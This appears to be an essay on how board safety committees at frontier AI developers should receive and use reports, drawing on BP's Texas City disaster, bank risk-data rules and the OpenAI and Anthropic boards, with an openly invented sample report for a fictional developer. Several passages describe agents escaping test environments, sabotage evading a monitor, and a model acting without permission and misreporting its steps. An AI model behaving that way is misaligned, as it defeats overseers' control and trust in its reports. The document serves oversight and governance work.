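Directors can hear things in private sessions that nobody will write down, but most of what they know will still come from papers. By the end of a quarter, a developer may hold thousands of test results, dozens of findings and several assurance reports. Somebody has to condense these into a report that a few busy people will read before a meeting, which always loses some information, partly in predictable ways.

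### What summaries hide

A separate line for high-risk activity shows failures that an overall average can hide. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 test environments in a quarter and its network restriction holds in 990 of them, so the report gives a success rate of 99%. If all ten failures occurred in the 20 environments that ran hacking tests, the restriction failed in half of the environments where failure was most dangerous.

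Many board papers rate each control green, amber or red. Colours are quick to read, but without a threshold behind each one, green may mean only that nobody has complained. The threshold also has to change over time. Campos and colleagues explain that any two of the risk a company will tolerate, the danger level of its model and the required strength of its controls determine the third. If a model becomes more capable and the company won't accept more risk, the controls have to become stronger. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions could therefore deserve green in March and red in June if the model became more capable in between.

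Staff also work to improve whatever their superiors measure. If directors track the average time to close an alert, staff can reduce it by investigating faster or by closing alerts without investigating, and the chart looks the same either way. It helps to add a second measure that would get worse if staff skipped investigations, such as the share of closed alerts that a reviewer had to reopen.

### What BP's directors received

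The oil company BP's directors received regular safety reports for years but still could not see how dangerous some of its refineries had become. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at the Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) urged BP to commission an outside review. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) is usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former secretary of state James Baker. It interviewed more than 700 people and read the annual reports that BP's management had written for the board's Environment and Ethics Assurance Committee for 1999 to 2005.

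The Panel's main distinction was between personal safety and process safety. Personal safety covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials and energy contained, and a failure can kill many people at once. BP had worked hard on personal safety, and it mistakenly took its falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too.

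The injury figures were accurate, but they measured a different danger. Investigators of three incidents at BP's Grangemouth complex in 2000 had already criticised the company for judging its performance by lost-time accidents, but BP did not apply the lesson at its American refineries.

The committee did receive warnings. The report for 2001 stated that a failure in the integrity of process equipment "remains a high risk issue for the company", and mentioned a major outage at Texas City. The report for 2004 described widespread tolerance of people breaking basic safety rules, with no material improvement on the year before. Each report also listed what management planned to do about such problems. Much the same problems came back three years running, so the Baker Panel concluded that management's response had not worked.

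The directors lacked measures of whether the plants were getting safer. In the report for 2002, management promised to monitor two useful ones, overdue inspections and escapes of dangerous material from equipment. Neither measure appeared in any later report to the committee. Meanwhile, escapes were increasing at the Toledo refinery, overdue inspections were increasing at Whiting, and reports from Texas City described a plant in decline.

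The reporting chain would have obscured these figures anyway. Each refinery manager reported once a year, and staff at each level combined the results before passing them on, so nobody two levels up could pick out an individual refinery.

Management offered the committee one encouraging trend that did concern equipment. Major incidents of this kind had fallen from 63 in 2002 to 37 in 2003, and those with high potential for harm from 477 to 402. If the underlying rate had stayed the same and the incidents were independent, a fall from 63 to 37 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The Baker Panel's objection that process accidents are too infrequent for a year-to-year change to mean much therefore seems too strong for these counts, though it is right about catastrophes. Two other problems seem more serious. The Panel thought BP's systems probably led to underreporting, so reports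 may have fallen while incidents did not. The committee also could not see trouble at a single refinery from a total for the whole company.

The report to directors for 2005, the year of the explosion, described safety performance as in line with BP's historical improvement "excluding the Texas City incident".

The Panel found that the board had not ensured, as a matter of best practice, that management put an effective process safety system in place. It was careful about this finding. It acknowledged the benefit of hindsight, did not suggest that the directors had broken any law, and had never met the board. Its recommendations for reporting were fairly concrete:

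- BP should develop a set of leading and lagging indicators for process safety, for use by managers, executives and the board.
- It should audit process safety effectively. Earlier audits had mostly checked legal compliance, and the same findings kept returning.
- The board should hire an independent monitor for at least five years to report to it annually on progress, and should itself report publicly.

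A simple side-by-side comparison of the reports for 2002 and 2003 might also have helped, because it would have shown that two promised measures were missing. A committee can require every report to include the same measures in the same order, and to give a reason whenever management drops one.

A frontier developer could easily repeat BP's mistake. It may have excellent figures on how often its chatbot refuses dangerous requests, and these may improve with every model, but they don't show whether an agent can get out of its test environment.

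### Leading and lagging indicators

A lagging indicator counts past failures, such as fires or leaks. A leading indicator, such as the number of overdue inspections, measures the condition of the safeguards before a failure happens. Directors need both. Serious failures are rare, so a company can go years with a perfect lagging record while its safeguards are failing. Leading indicators change sooner, but they are useful only if they predict harm.

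Counts of overdue work also need careful definitions. BP counted overdue inspections by individual inspection point, not by piece of equipment, and one total included 210 points on equipment that was out of service.

According to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022), BP had collected some information that could have served as process safety indicators but had not used it systematically. The refining industry had no standard indicators, and in 2007 the CSB recommended that the American Petroleum Institute (API, a trade association) and the United Steelworkers union write them. The result was API's *Recommended Practice 754*, which sorts indicators into four tiers. The first two are suitable for public reporting across the industry, and the other two are for use inside each plant. The middle column below follows the tier names in API's (2016) edition. The right-hand column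 is a suggestion for how the tiers might carry over to AI.

| Tier | At a refinery | At a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The more serious process safety events, such as a large release of flammable gas | A model enters another organisation's systems, or helps someone to cause serious harm |
| 2 | Less serious process safety events | A model reaches the internet without permission but does no damage |
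| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | A barrier blocks an escape attempt, or a monitor raises a severe alert that proves true |
| 4 | Operating discipline and the performance of management systems | Monitor coverage, overdue fixes, and drills that staff held on time |

Most of the early warning comes from the lower half of the table. In June 2026, the missing monitors on OpenAI's hacking tests would have appeared under Tier 4, weeks before the company had anything to report under Tier 1.

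A committee should pick its important controls first, then its indicators. Oil and gas producers do this too. JPT's *Revised Report IOGP Focuses Process Safety KPIs* describes their indicators as a way to assess the health of the barriers between a hazard and a major incident. A company that starts with what its dashboards already show will probably end up with something like injury rates instead of a measure of its important controls.

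### What banks learned about risk data

Good indicators still depend on good records. The financial crisis that began in 2007 revealed that banks' computer systems could not support the management of their own risks. In January 2013 the Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, issued a set of principles for risk data known as BCBS 239. There are 14, of which 11 are for banks and three for supervisors, as Kutler (2026), in *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete*, explains. Four of them suit AI safety reporting particularly well:

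- Accuracy. Banks should combine their data largely by automated means, to keep errors down, in the wording given by Open Risk Manual's *BCBS 239*. A developer's coverage figure should likewise come straight from its logs. If somebody typed it into a slide, a director should ask where they got it.
- Completeness. A bank must capture all the material risk data across its whole group. Gable's *What is BCBS 239* observes that many efforts fail here, because each local system can be consistent while the total misses something. At a developer, the research, product and contractor platforms may each keep sound records that leave out activity between them.
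- Timeliness. How quickly the data must arrive depends on how volatile and how critical the risk is, according to the text in Collibra's *How to achieve data quality excellence for BCBS 239 risk data aggregation*.
- Adaptability. A bank should be able to answer questions that nobody planned for, including in a crisis.

Banks had three years to comply with the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's principles for risk data aggregation. The committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) assessed 31 of the world's most important banks, using data from June 2022. Only two banks complied fully with every principle, and no principle had full compliance from all 31. Average ratings for timeliness and for the accuracy of reports had worsened since 2019, although this may be partly because some supervisors had started to examine banks more closely. Kutler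 reports that the consultancy PwC charted the same results with green arrows for scores that had risen. The overall average had risen by 0.03 on a four-point scale. A reader could take a green arrow for a good score when it shows only that the score has risen and the score is still poor.

The Basel Committee blamed banks' unreliable reporting on old and fragmented computer systems, manual work, inadequate budgets and boards that paid too little attention. Frontier developers have fewer old systems, but they change their systems much faster. If large banks still cannot reliably produce complete and accurate reports after a decade of pressure from supervisors, a developer that promises its directors a complete and accurate dashboard within one quarter is probably promising too much. Management should mark the figures it does not trust.

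### A two-page report for an invented developer

Fenmoor AI is fictional, and every name, date and figure in its report is invented. The report covers April to June 2027, and the committee meets on 15 July.

*Fenmoor AI: report to the Safety Committee, second quarter of 2027 (invented)*

*1. Controls*

| Control | Coverage | Last test | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor of agents' reasoning and actions | 96% of internal agent activity, by computing time | 7–11 June, internal audit | Flagged 188 of 200 planted cases (94%); threshold 90% | Probably 90–97% on cases like these, which were all coding tasks |
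| Network restriction on hacking tests | 100% of tests | 10–12 May, internal audit | No escapes in 300 attempts; threshold none | Failure rate could be up to 1%; the supplier changed the software on 2 June |
| Filter against biological misuse | 58% of customer traffic, checked against billing records | 14 June, outside evaluator | Blocked 495 of 500 harmful requests (99%); threshold 95% | Probably above 97% on requests like these |
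| Emergency stop for training runs | All 12 runs in progress | 22 June, drill by management | Average of 13 minutes; threshold 15; slowest run 71 | One drill, during office hours |
| Limits on copying model weights | Not known | November 2026 | Not known | The company has since moved the weights to new storage |

*2. Changes since last quarter*

- Staff began using a new model, Fen-4, on 18 May. Internal audit tested the monitor on it in June.
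- A cloud partner began selling our models on 12 April and now carries 42% of customer traffic.
- Overdue fixes fell from seven to three.
- Staff reported eight near misses, down from 19.

*3. Findings*

- On 11 June, an agent in a hacking test reached an outside website for 40 minutes through a shared software cache. It entered no outside system. The chair heard the same day. Action complete, not verified.
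- On 20 April, staff comparing billing records with filter logs found that the biological filter was not running on the cloud partner's traffic. Open.
- On Sunday 30 May, a severe monitor alert went unanswered for five hours. It was a false alarm. This was the third unanswered alert in a year. Open.

*4. Overdue fixes*

Six fixes have missed their original deadlines. These three could lead to serious harm.

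| Fix | Original deadline | Current deadline | Days late on 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give each hacking test its own software cache | 28 February | 31 August | 122 |
| Stop a run automatically if nobody answers a severe alert | 15 March | 30 September | 107 |
| Connect the biological filter to the cloud partner | 15 May | 15 May | 46 |

*5. Disagreement*

The outside evaluator planted 50 cases in which an agent sabotaged research. The monitor flagged 31 (62%). Management considers the cases unrealistically hard because the evaluator had studied the monitor before writing them. The evaluator replies that a capable model could learn the same things about the monitor.

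*6. Decisions requested*

- A. Approve the start of training for Fen-5 on 2 August.
- B. Accept the risk from unfiltered partner traffic until 30 September.
- C. Postpone the test of limits on copying weights from July to November.

### What a director should notice

The biological filter blocked 99% of the harmful requests in its test, but it runs on only 58% of customer traffic, which the result column doesn't show. If harmful requests are spread evenly across traffic, the filter stops about 57% of them (0.99 × 0.58), and probably fewer if they are not. Approving Request B would leave the other 42% of traffic without the filter for another 11 weeks. Directors could ask whether Fenmoor can offer the partner only an older, weaker model until the filter is connected, and whether anyone has searched the partner's traffic since April for signs of misuse.

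The network restriction passed all 300 attempts in May, and an agent got out in June. Both entries are true, but the supplier changed the software between the two dates, so the May result applies to a system that Fenmoor no longer runs. The result line should read "not known" until someone tests the restriction again. Directors would also want to know whether the software change allowed the escape or the testers missed a route that already existed in May. If the testers missed it, the test needs improving.

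Each of the three findings matches an overdue fix. The agent escaped through the shared cache that Fenmoor had planned to split up by February. The alert went unanswered while the automatic stop was more than two months late, and the filter gap is still open 46 days after its deadline. This connection appears nowhere in the report, and management may not have noticed it. The obvious question is who agreed to move the first two deadlines, and whether they knew what could go wrong in the meantime.

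Management completed three of the seven overdue fixes and gave three others new deadlines, while two more became overdue. That leaves three overdue by the current deadlines, but six by the original ones. Both numbers are accurate, but the lower one appears under "changes" and the higher one a page later.

The fall in reported near misses deserves the same suspicion. The Baker Panel compared near misses to close calls on the road, which drivers have more often than accidents. A company that records very few near misses may be unusually safe, or its staff may have stopped reporting them. Directors could ask which teams reported none, and whether those teams did less risky work or had a new manager.

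The emergency stop took 13 minutes on average, under the threshold of 15, but one of the twelve runs took 71 minutes to stop. The other eleven took about eight minutes each. If the slow one was the largest run, with the most capable model, then the control failed where Fenmoor most needed it. The threshold should apply to every run rather than to the average. The next drill should also take place on a Sunday night, given what happened on 30 May.

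The disagreement over the monitor is harder to settle. Fifty cases is a small sample, but the statistical range around the 62% result runs from about 48% to 74%, so bad luck does not explain a result this far below the 90% threshold. Management fairly objects that the evaluator knew the monitor's weaknesses, but internal audit tested only coding tasks, so nobody has shown that the monitor works on research. The directors can leave open who is right and ask both sides to agree on a new test before anyone runs it, with some cases written by people who have studied the monitor and some by people who have not. They should also ask how much of Fen-5's training would involve the kind of work on which the monitor did badly.

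Based on these two pages, a committee could reasonably refuse request C because it would leave the limits on copying weights untested for a year. It might accept the risk in request B for two weeks if the partner gets only the weaker model. It would probably defer request A until Fenmoor has split the cache, retested the restriction and settled the question about the monitor. Management may say that deferring A puts the August start at risk. That is a real cost, and the directors should see the figure, but most of the work was due months ago.

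### When reports should arrive

BP's committee received its main safety report once a year. At a company that replaces its models every few months, an annual report would often describe controls on models no longer in use. Three kinds of report seem to be enough.

The quarterly report should reach directors about a week before the meeting, with figures no more than a few weeks old. It should list every urgent notice sent since the last meeting, so that members who did not receive them can see any pattern.

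The committee should also receive a report before each major training run or release. Before a training run, the model does not exist yet, so measuring what it can do and searching it for unexpected dangers have to wait. Campos and colleagues point out that a developer can still do much of the work beforehand, including modelling the risks, setting its risk tolerance and fixing the thresholds for controls. The report before a run should therefore give the thresholds, the controls that will cover the run, the open findings that affect those controls, and the results that would lead staff to pause the run. The report before a release can use the same page with the measurements filled in.

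The committee should approve the definition of "major", because otherwise management could avoid a report by splitting one run into two. It should also treat the first internal use of a much more capable model as a release. A rule limited to public releases would not have covered the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

Immediate notices are for events that meet the triggers the committee has agreed in advance. Management should send them even if half the facts are missing and correct them later, because a notice delayed until there is a full explanation is likely to arrive after the decision it should have informed.

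A company also needs practice at answering questions outside this timetable. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) reports that some banks still struggle to produce unplanned reports in a crisis, and suggests that they practise in normal times. Twice a year, a chair could ask without warning which models had internet access last Tuesday and which monitors were running on them, and allow 24 hours for an answer. If the answer came late or changed the following week, the committee would have reason to doubt the quarterly figures too.

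### Two pages or the whole file

The reason to limit the report to two pages is that directors will read it and management will have to rank its problems, though two pages may seem too few for systems this complicated. BP's committee had plenty of prose about risks and plans, and more would hardly have helped.

Whoever shortens the report decides what directors don't see. Letting directors trace any figure back to its source guards against this better than a longer report does, because management also chooses what goes into a 200-page pack, and it is easier to bury something there. Tracing a figure requires a record of where it came from and what people or software did to it, which banks call data lineage. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision says that banks still find data lineage difficult and expensive, so a developer should probably start with the few figures in the controls table.

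Directors can then make spot checks. If each of three members picks one number at every quarterly meeting and asks staff to trace it to the original logs, the committee will check 12 numbers a year. This is a small sample, but staff will not know in advance which numbers to prepare. Some evidence will be too sensitive to send out, but directors can read it at the company's offices.

At least one committee member has to understand what the committee is shown. After Texas City, the CSB called on BP to appoint an additional director with expertise in process safety (*U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*). An AI committee that lacks a member with comparable expertise could hire its own technical adviser, who should be loyal to the committee and whose pay should not depend on management.

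### Common measures and fitted ones

If every developer used the same measures, directors could tell whether monitor coverage of 96% is normal or poor. The chemical industry wanted common measures for the same reason. In 2006 the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body, set out to find leading and lagging measures for comparing companies. It published its definitions in December 2007, and they became the basis of API 754 in April 2010.

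Comparing companies has drawbacks. Companies that know they will be ranked have a reason to count in their own favor. A developer that searches its old transcripts thoroughly will also report more incidents than one that never looks. The most informative measures tend to be the hardest to compare, because a monitor's recall depends on the model it watches and on the cases testers planted.

API's division is a sensible compromise. For AI, the common part could be short: the number of times a model entered outside systems or reached the internet without permission, how serious each case was, and the share of agent activity under monitoring, measured in one agreed unit. API's third edition, from 2021, made severity weighting mandatory, which stops a disaster from counting the same as a small leak. Each developer could then choose its own measures for the rest, and its committee should insist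 that they stay the same from quarter to quarter, because directors learn more from a company's own trend than from a shaky comparison with a rival.

A committee should not wait for the common part. The CSB closed its recommendation on indicators only in October 2022, more than 15 years after making it. It was still not entirely satisfied, because the drafting committee included no regulators, environmental groups or community leaders. The six companies that signed the White House Accord have agreed to work out standards among themselves, which could produce the same gap. Outsiders bear much of the risk from these models and might choose different things to count.

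## What a board committee cannot do, even with good reports

Consistent measures are useful only to directors who can do something with them. For a good report to produce good oversight, five things have to be true:

- The directors receive the truth.
- They understand it.
- They have time to act on it.
- They have the power to act.
- They are willing to use that power.

If each of these five conditions held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If better reports raised truth and understanding to 95% each, all five would hold about 46% of the time (0.95² × 0.8³), which is a big gain, but the committee would still fail more often than it succeeded. These figures are invented, and the conditions are not independent, since directors who are willing to act will usually demand better information too.

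### The board that fired Sam Altman

OpenAI's board fired Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023 and said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that people still dispute what led to the decision.

Helen Toner, one of those directors, gave examples in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board had learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. She also said Altman had more than once given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well the processes worked. Altman has said he disagrees with her recollection.

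WilmerHale, an outside law firm, reviewed the firing and concluded that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about AI safety. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board that succeeded Toner's, cited this conclusion in reply to her. But both accounts could be right. Directors may lose trust in a chief executive partly because they cannot rely on what he tells them about safety, even if they don't think any particular product is dangerous. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and the summary does not settle whether Toner's examples are accurate.

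If Toner is right that OpenAI's board was not told about ChatGPT before its launch, managers may not have meant to hide it. OpenAI presented it as a research preview, and Altman still calls the 2022 version a "bumbling preview", according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). If a rule covers only major launches, managers will not report a launch they expect to be minor. A committee could avoid this by asking to hear about every system before the public first uses it, however minor it seems.

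Reporting rules cannot always stop a chief executive who wants to mislead the board, but directors in 2026 can have sources that Toner's board lacked. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, announced in November, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols include an on-site environment, discussions with employees and a process for resolving disputes. An executive would find it harder to mislead four outside organisations as well as the directors. The committee benefits only if it hears what the assessors find, including anything they later settle with management.

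### Who on the committee understands the models

OpenAI's committee has fairly strong technical knowledge, since Zico Kolter, its chair, and Paul Christiano are both AI researchers. Experience in neighbouring fields may be less useful than it seems. Kolter told O'Brien that some of the committee's topics are specific to this kind of model and have no real equivalent in traditional security.

Anthropic's Safety and Risk Committee consists of a drug company's chief executive and a former White House official. When the chief executive, Vas Narasimhan, joined the board, Anthropic emphasised his experience of getting powerful new technology to people safely and at scale. He should know how a drug trial can mislead and the consequences of stopping one, but he is less likely to know whether a monitor's test cases resemble what a model would really do.

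OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra involved both a judgement about acceptable risk and a technical judgement. In Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026), Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a balance between a model that keeps working on its own and one that takes shortcuts when a task gets hard, a fault the industry calls "laziness". A director needs no technical training to decide how much unauthorised action to accept for a more persistent assistant. But somebody has to know whether the tests measure unauthorised action properly, and whether the model behaved better because it recognised them.

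A committee can manage with one expert member, or with none if it has expert staff who work only for it. Relying on one expert member is risky on a committee of two, because that person may fall ill or have to step aside over a conflict of interest. Experts are also often less independent, since many of the people who know these models best have worked for the companies that build them. Christiano's time at OpenAI gave him knowledge that an outsider would take years to acquire, but it also means he now oversees the work of former colleagues.

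### Part-time directors

Narasimhan, Kolter and Christiano all have demanding jobs elsewhere. If each member of a two-person committee spent a generous 200 hours a year on committee work, they would have 400 hours, or about ten weeks of one employee's time, to oversee a company like Anthropic. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff in September 2026, according to thezvi.

Staff would help a committee more than longer meetings would. Under the 2025 restructuring agreements, OpenAI's company must give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. Not For Private Gain reports that the contract for this support is not public. It also reports that, as of September 2026, the nonprofit had no chief executive and had hired people for grants and general operations but apparently none for oversight.

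Taylor gave a partial answer when he testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman. He said the company is the part of OpenAI that does AI research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain finds this worrying, though it accepts that the nonprofit was never meant to do safety research. Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have been thinking of the committee. But overseeing research takes staff too, and OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how many people work for the committee and what they cost.

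### Deciding before the incident

A committee cannot run an emergency response, however many staff it has. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, an agent in an OpenAI training run reached an outside chatbot on 20 September 2026. OpenAI's monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. A committee that meets four times a year is, on average, about six weeks from its next meeting when an incident starts.

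Even the staff were slow by OpenAI's own standard. The rule it announced in August allows about an hour between a severe alert and a pause, so staff either rated this alert below severe or missed the deadline.

Directors have to decide in advance and leave other people to carry out their decisions. They can approve the limits at which an activity must stop, name the people on each shift who may stop it without asking permission, and promise that nobody will suffer for stopping it in good faith.

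Directors should set the limits, as a simple example shows. Suppose stopping a run needlessly costs $2 million, while letting a real escape continue costs $200 million. Stopping makes sense whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 2/200, or 1%. An engineer who thinks that chance is 10% should stop the run, even though nine out of ten such stops will be needless and colleagues will complain about most of them. The engineer can estimate the chance that the alert is real, but the $200 million figure is a judgement about how much harm to other people matters, and someone with a schedule to meet shouldn't have to make it alone in the middle of the night.

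Delegating the power to stop a run gives some control back to management, which the committee is supposed to check. But directors can still review every case in which staff reached a limit and carried on, and tighten the limits afterwards. They would lose more control by keeping the decision for themselves, because they could only make it too late.

### Legal power and its limits

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and no duty to increase profits for shareholders. After they dismissed him, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, pressure for his return came from Microsoft (OpenAI's main investor), venture capitalists, and employees who held valuable equity. The directors could not make anyone keep working or investing without him.

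The directors had also given the public very little evidence. If they had been able to show employees a dated record of their questions and Altman's answers, they might have kept more support. They might still have lost, because documents do not always persuade people with a lot of money at stake.

OpenAI's present committee can delay a release, a smaller power than firing the chief executive and an easier one to use. A delay leaves the chief executive in his job and costs investors a few weeks of revenue, so fewer people have reason to revolt.

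The committee still has to notice that it should intervene. Stokel-Walker explains that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal group assesses a model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. On that account, the release goes ahead unless the committee steps in, so a committee that is busy or poorly informed has in effect agreed. Requiring the committee's written approval for every major release would reverse that default.

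### What OpenAI's committee has done

In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. On 12 May 2026, he testified in court to the two formal requests for a delay. He said that requests for data had held up models many other times, and that there had been no pushback.

This is the best public evidence that a board committee can affect what an AI company does. The requests for data suggest that a director can delay a release without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. If the committee asks for a missing test result, the release waits until the result arrives.

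Kolter did not describe the delayed models, the reasons for the delays or their length, so it is hard to judge how much the delays mattered. A lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything expensive. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, made a similar point about Anthropic in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, saying that the real test comes if and when the public benefit becomes costly.

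The committee is also a small part of a board whose members have other loyalties. The Foundation has 11 directors, and nine of them also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the restructuring's first year. To win a disputed vote of the Foundation's board, Kolter and Christiano would need four of those nine. Some directors also have business ties. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner, and the review states that Adam D'Angelo had a personal stake in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. None of this proves that anyone has voted the wrong way on safety.

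OpenAI's defence rests on the terms of the restructuring, chiefly the mission-only rule for safety and security decisions. Directors who serve on both boards must also take yearly training on their separate duties. The attorneys general also defined "safety and security issues" to include everything the committee's members do and decide, as Not For Private Gain explained in an earlier update. That definition should help a committee that wants to take on more, because the mission-only rule applies to any subject it takes up. It does not settle how far the committee's contractual right of approval extends.

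OpenAI has also changed the committee's membership. Altman left in 2024. When Christiano joined in September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and Taylor said he would strengthen the committee's work. *OpenAI Report Card* describes the appointment as closer to a public relations move, made about six weeks before a deadline and during an uproar over safety. The timing does look convenient, but a company that wanted a quiet committee would probably not have picked a researcher known for taking catastrophic risk seriously.

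Secrecy is the criticism that OpenAI could answer most easily. The public learned of the two delays only because Musk sued. Some confidentiality is reasonable, since directors speak more freely in private and describing a weakness may help attackers, but neither reason applies to the date and length of a delay once the model is out. OpenAI must publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. Not For Private Gain calls for that report to include when the committee used its powers, what the committee knew about earlier incidents and what staff it has. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not published its first report, which was due about a month later.

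### Astra and its shelved successor

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. Later that month, it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. The committee presumably reviewed GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI sends it every major release. Published accounts do not show what the committee asked for, whether it delayed anything, or whether it had any part in the decision to shelve the GPT-6.1 Astra release.

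Jain told The Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved because it "didn't quite meet the bar", Mint reports. In tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, and it was less honest than Astra about which steps it had taken.

That explanation fits at least three accounts of what happened. Management may have decided by itself and told the committee afterwards. It may have expected the committee to refuse and avoided the argument. Or the committee may have asked for the tests that the model failed. In the second and third cases the committee mattered a great deal, even though the minutes would show no formal veto. Counting vetoes is therefore a poor way to measure a committee, because a low count could mean that it is strong enough to rarely need them or too weak to try. It would be more useful to know when the directors first saw the test results and whether management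 had already decided by then.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed its two-member committee only in October 2026, and there is no testimony about it like Kolter's, so it is unclear whether the committee has ever delayed a model.

The prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on a release. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI and law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy partly answers the question by leaving most of these decisions to management, though the board can change the policy.

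The Long-Term Benefit Trust picks most of Anthropic's directors and can generally remove them, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Trust also advises the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risk, as CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports.

If the trustees thought a release was dangerous and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed, they would have no direct power to dismiss him, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to work through the board, where a majority is four of seven votes. The Trust elects three directors outright. It nominates a fourth, but Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee. Head Topics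 expects the founders to control that committee, and Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, sits on it. If the committee withheld its consent and the fourth director sided with management, the Trust would need to win over one of the three directors whom other stockholders elect, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes in those elections.

The trustees might win that contest, but probably not before the release. The threat of it may still make management listen earlier.

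In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can also overrule the Trust. A few months before the filing, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) complained in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that the Trust's governing agreement was not public and that its trustees served only one-year terms. Such short terms are a weakness if trustees can lose their seats a few months after raising an objection.

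Anthropic's general counsel told worried investors in 2023 that what had happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. Anthropic has thought harder than OpenAI about how its board is elected. But its employees and customers can leave too, and neither the Trust nor the founders' special share can prevent that.

Founders with this much power could use it to protect safety from impatient investors, and Anthropic presents the arrangement that way. It warns in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon opportunities for its public purpose. But according to thezvi, Anthropic also claims there that it will lose to its rivals if its AI does not help build the next generation of AI, and it will not slow down alone. A safety committee that wanted a long pause would be arguing against the company's stated plan.

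### When one founder has the votes

Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta and is its chairman and chief executive. A committee of Meta's board can refuse him something only as long as he lets its members stay. SpaceX's share sale similarly concentrated power in Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

Shareholder activists tried for years to raise child safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company pushed back. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. The directors could have had excellent reports on the problem throughout those years and still had no power to overrule Mark Zuckerberg.

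One advantage of control by one person is that a founder can stop a model at once, and no coalition of investors could reverse the decision, as one helped to reverse the board's decision at OpenAI in 2023. But whether the model is stopped then depends almost entirely on what the founder wants.

A founder can also give some power away. Meta set up an Oversight Board of outsiders who can make binding decisions to remove or restore particular posts. Yoshino and Lemos, who are members, count more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and say Meta has adopted about three-quarters of the recommendations at least in part. They want AI companies to create similar bodies with irrevocable funding, fixed terms and published reasons for their decisions. Meta's example shows that a founder-controlled company will accept binding decisions from outsiders when the decision is about a post,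 which costs almost nothing to restore. No AI company has let outsiders of this kind decide whether to halt a flagship model, which could cost billions.

### Committees and public regulation

Some people conclude from this that boards are too weak a check and that governments must act as the check instead. Toner and her former colleague Tasha McCauley argued in 2024 that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit for its decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

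The best reason for this view is that a committee can stop only its own company. Suppose directors delay a dangerous model by six months and a rival releases an equally dangerous one after two. The public avoids the danger for two months, and the cautious company loses customers for the other four. OpenAI made much the same complaint in an essay published on ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, saying that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that its September pause hurt it competitively. It wants shared standards that require safeguards before models pass each new capability threshold. As a leading developer, OpenAI has an interest in how those thresholds are drawn, but its complaint is still reasonable.

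Governments can also obtain documents from several companies at once. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission formally demanded records on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. A director at either company sees only that company's records and cannot compare the two.

But regulators need truth, understanding, time, power and will as much as directors do, and many of them have less technical knowledge than Kolter. Yoshino and Lemos accept that legislation is necessary but point out that by the time lawmakers have dealt with one generation of technology, companies have moved on to the next. Kolter's committee delayed models when releases did not need approval from any American regulator. The delays, even if short, presumably made the people who used those models a little safer.

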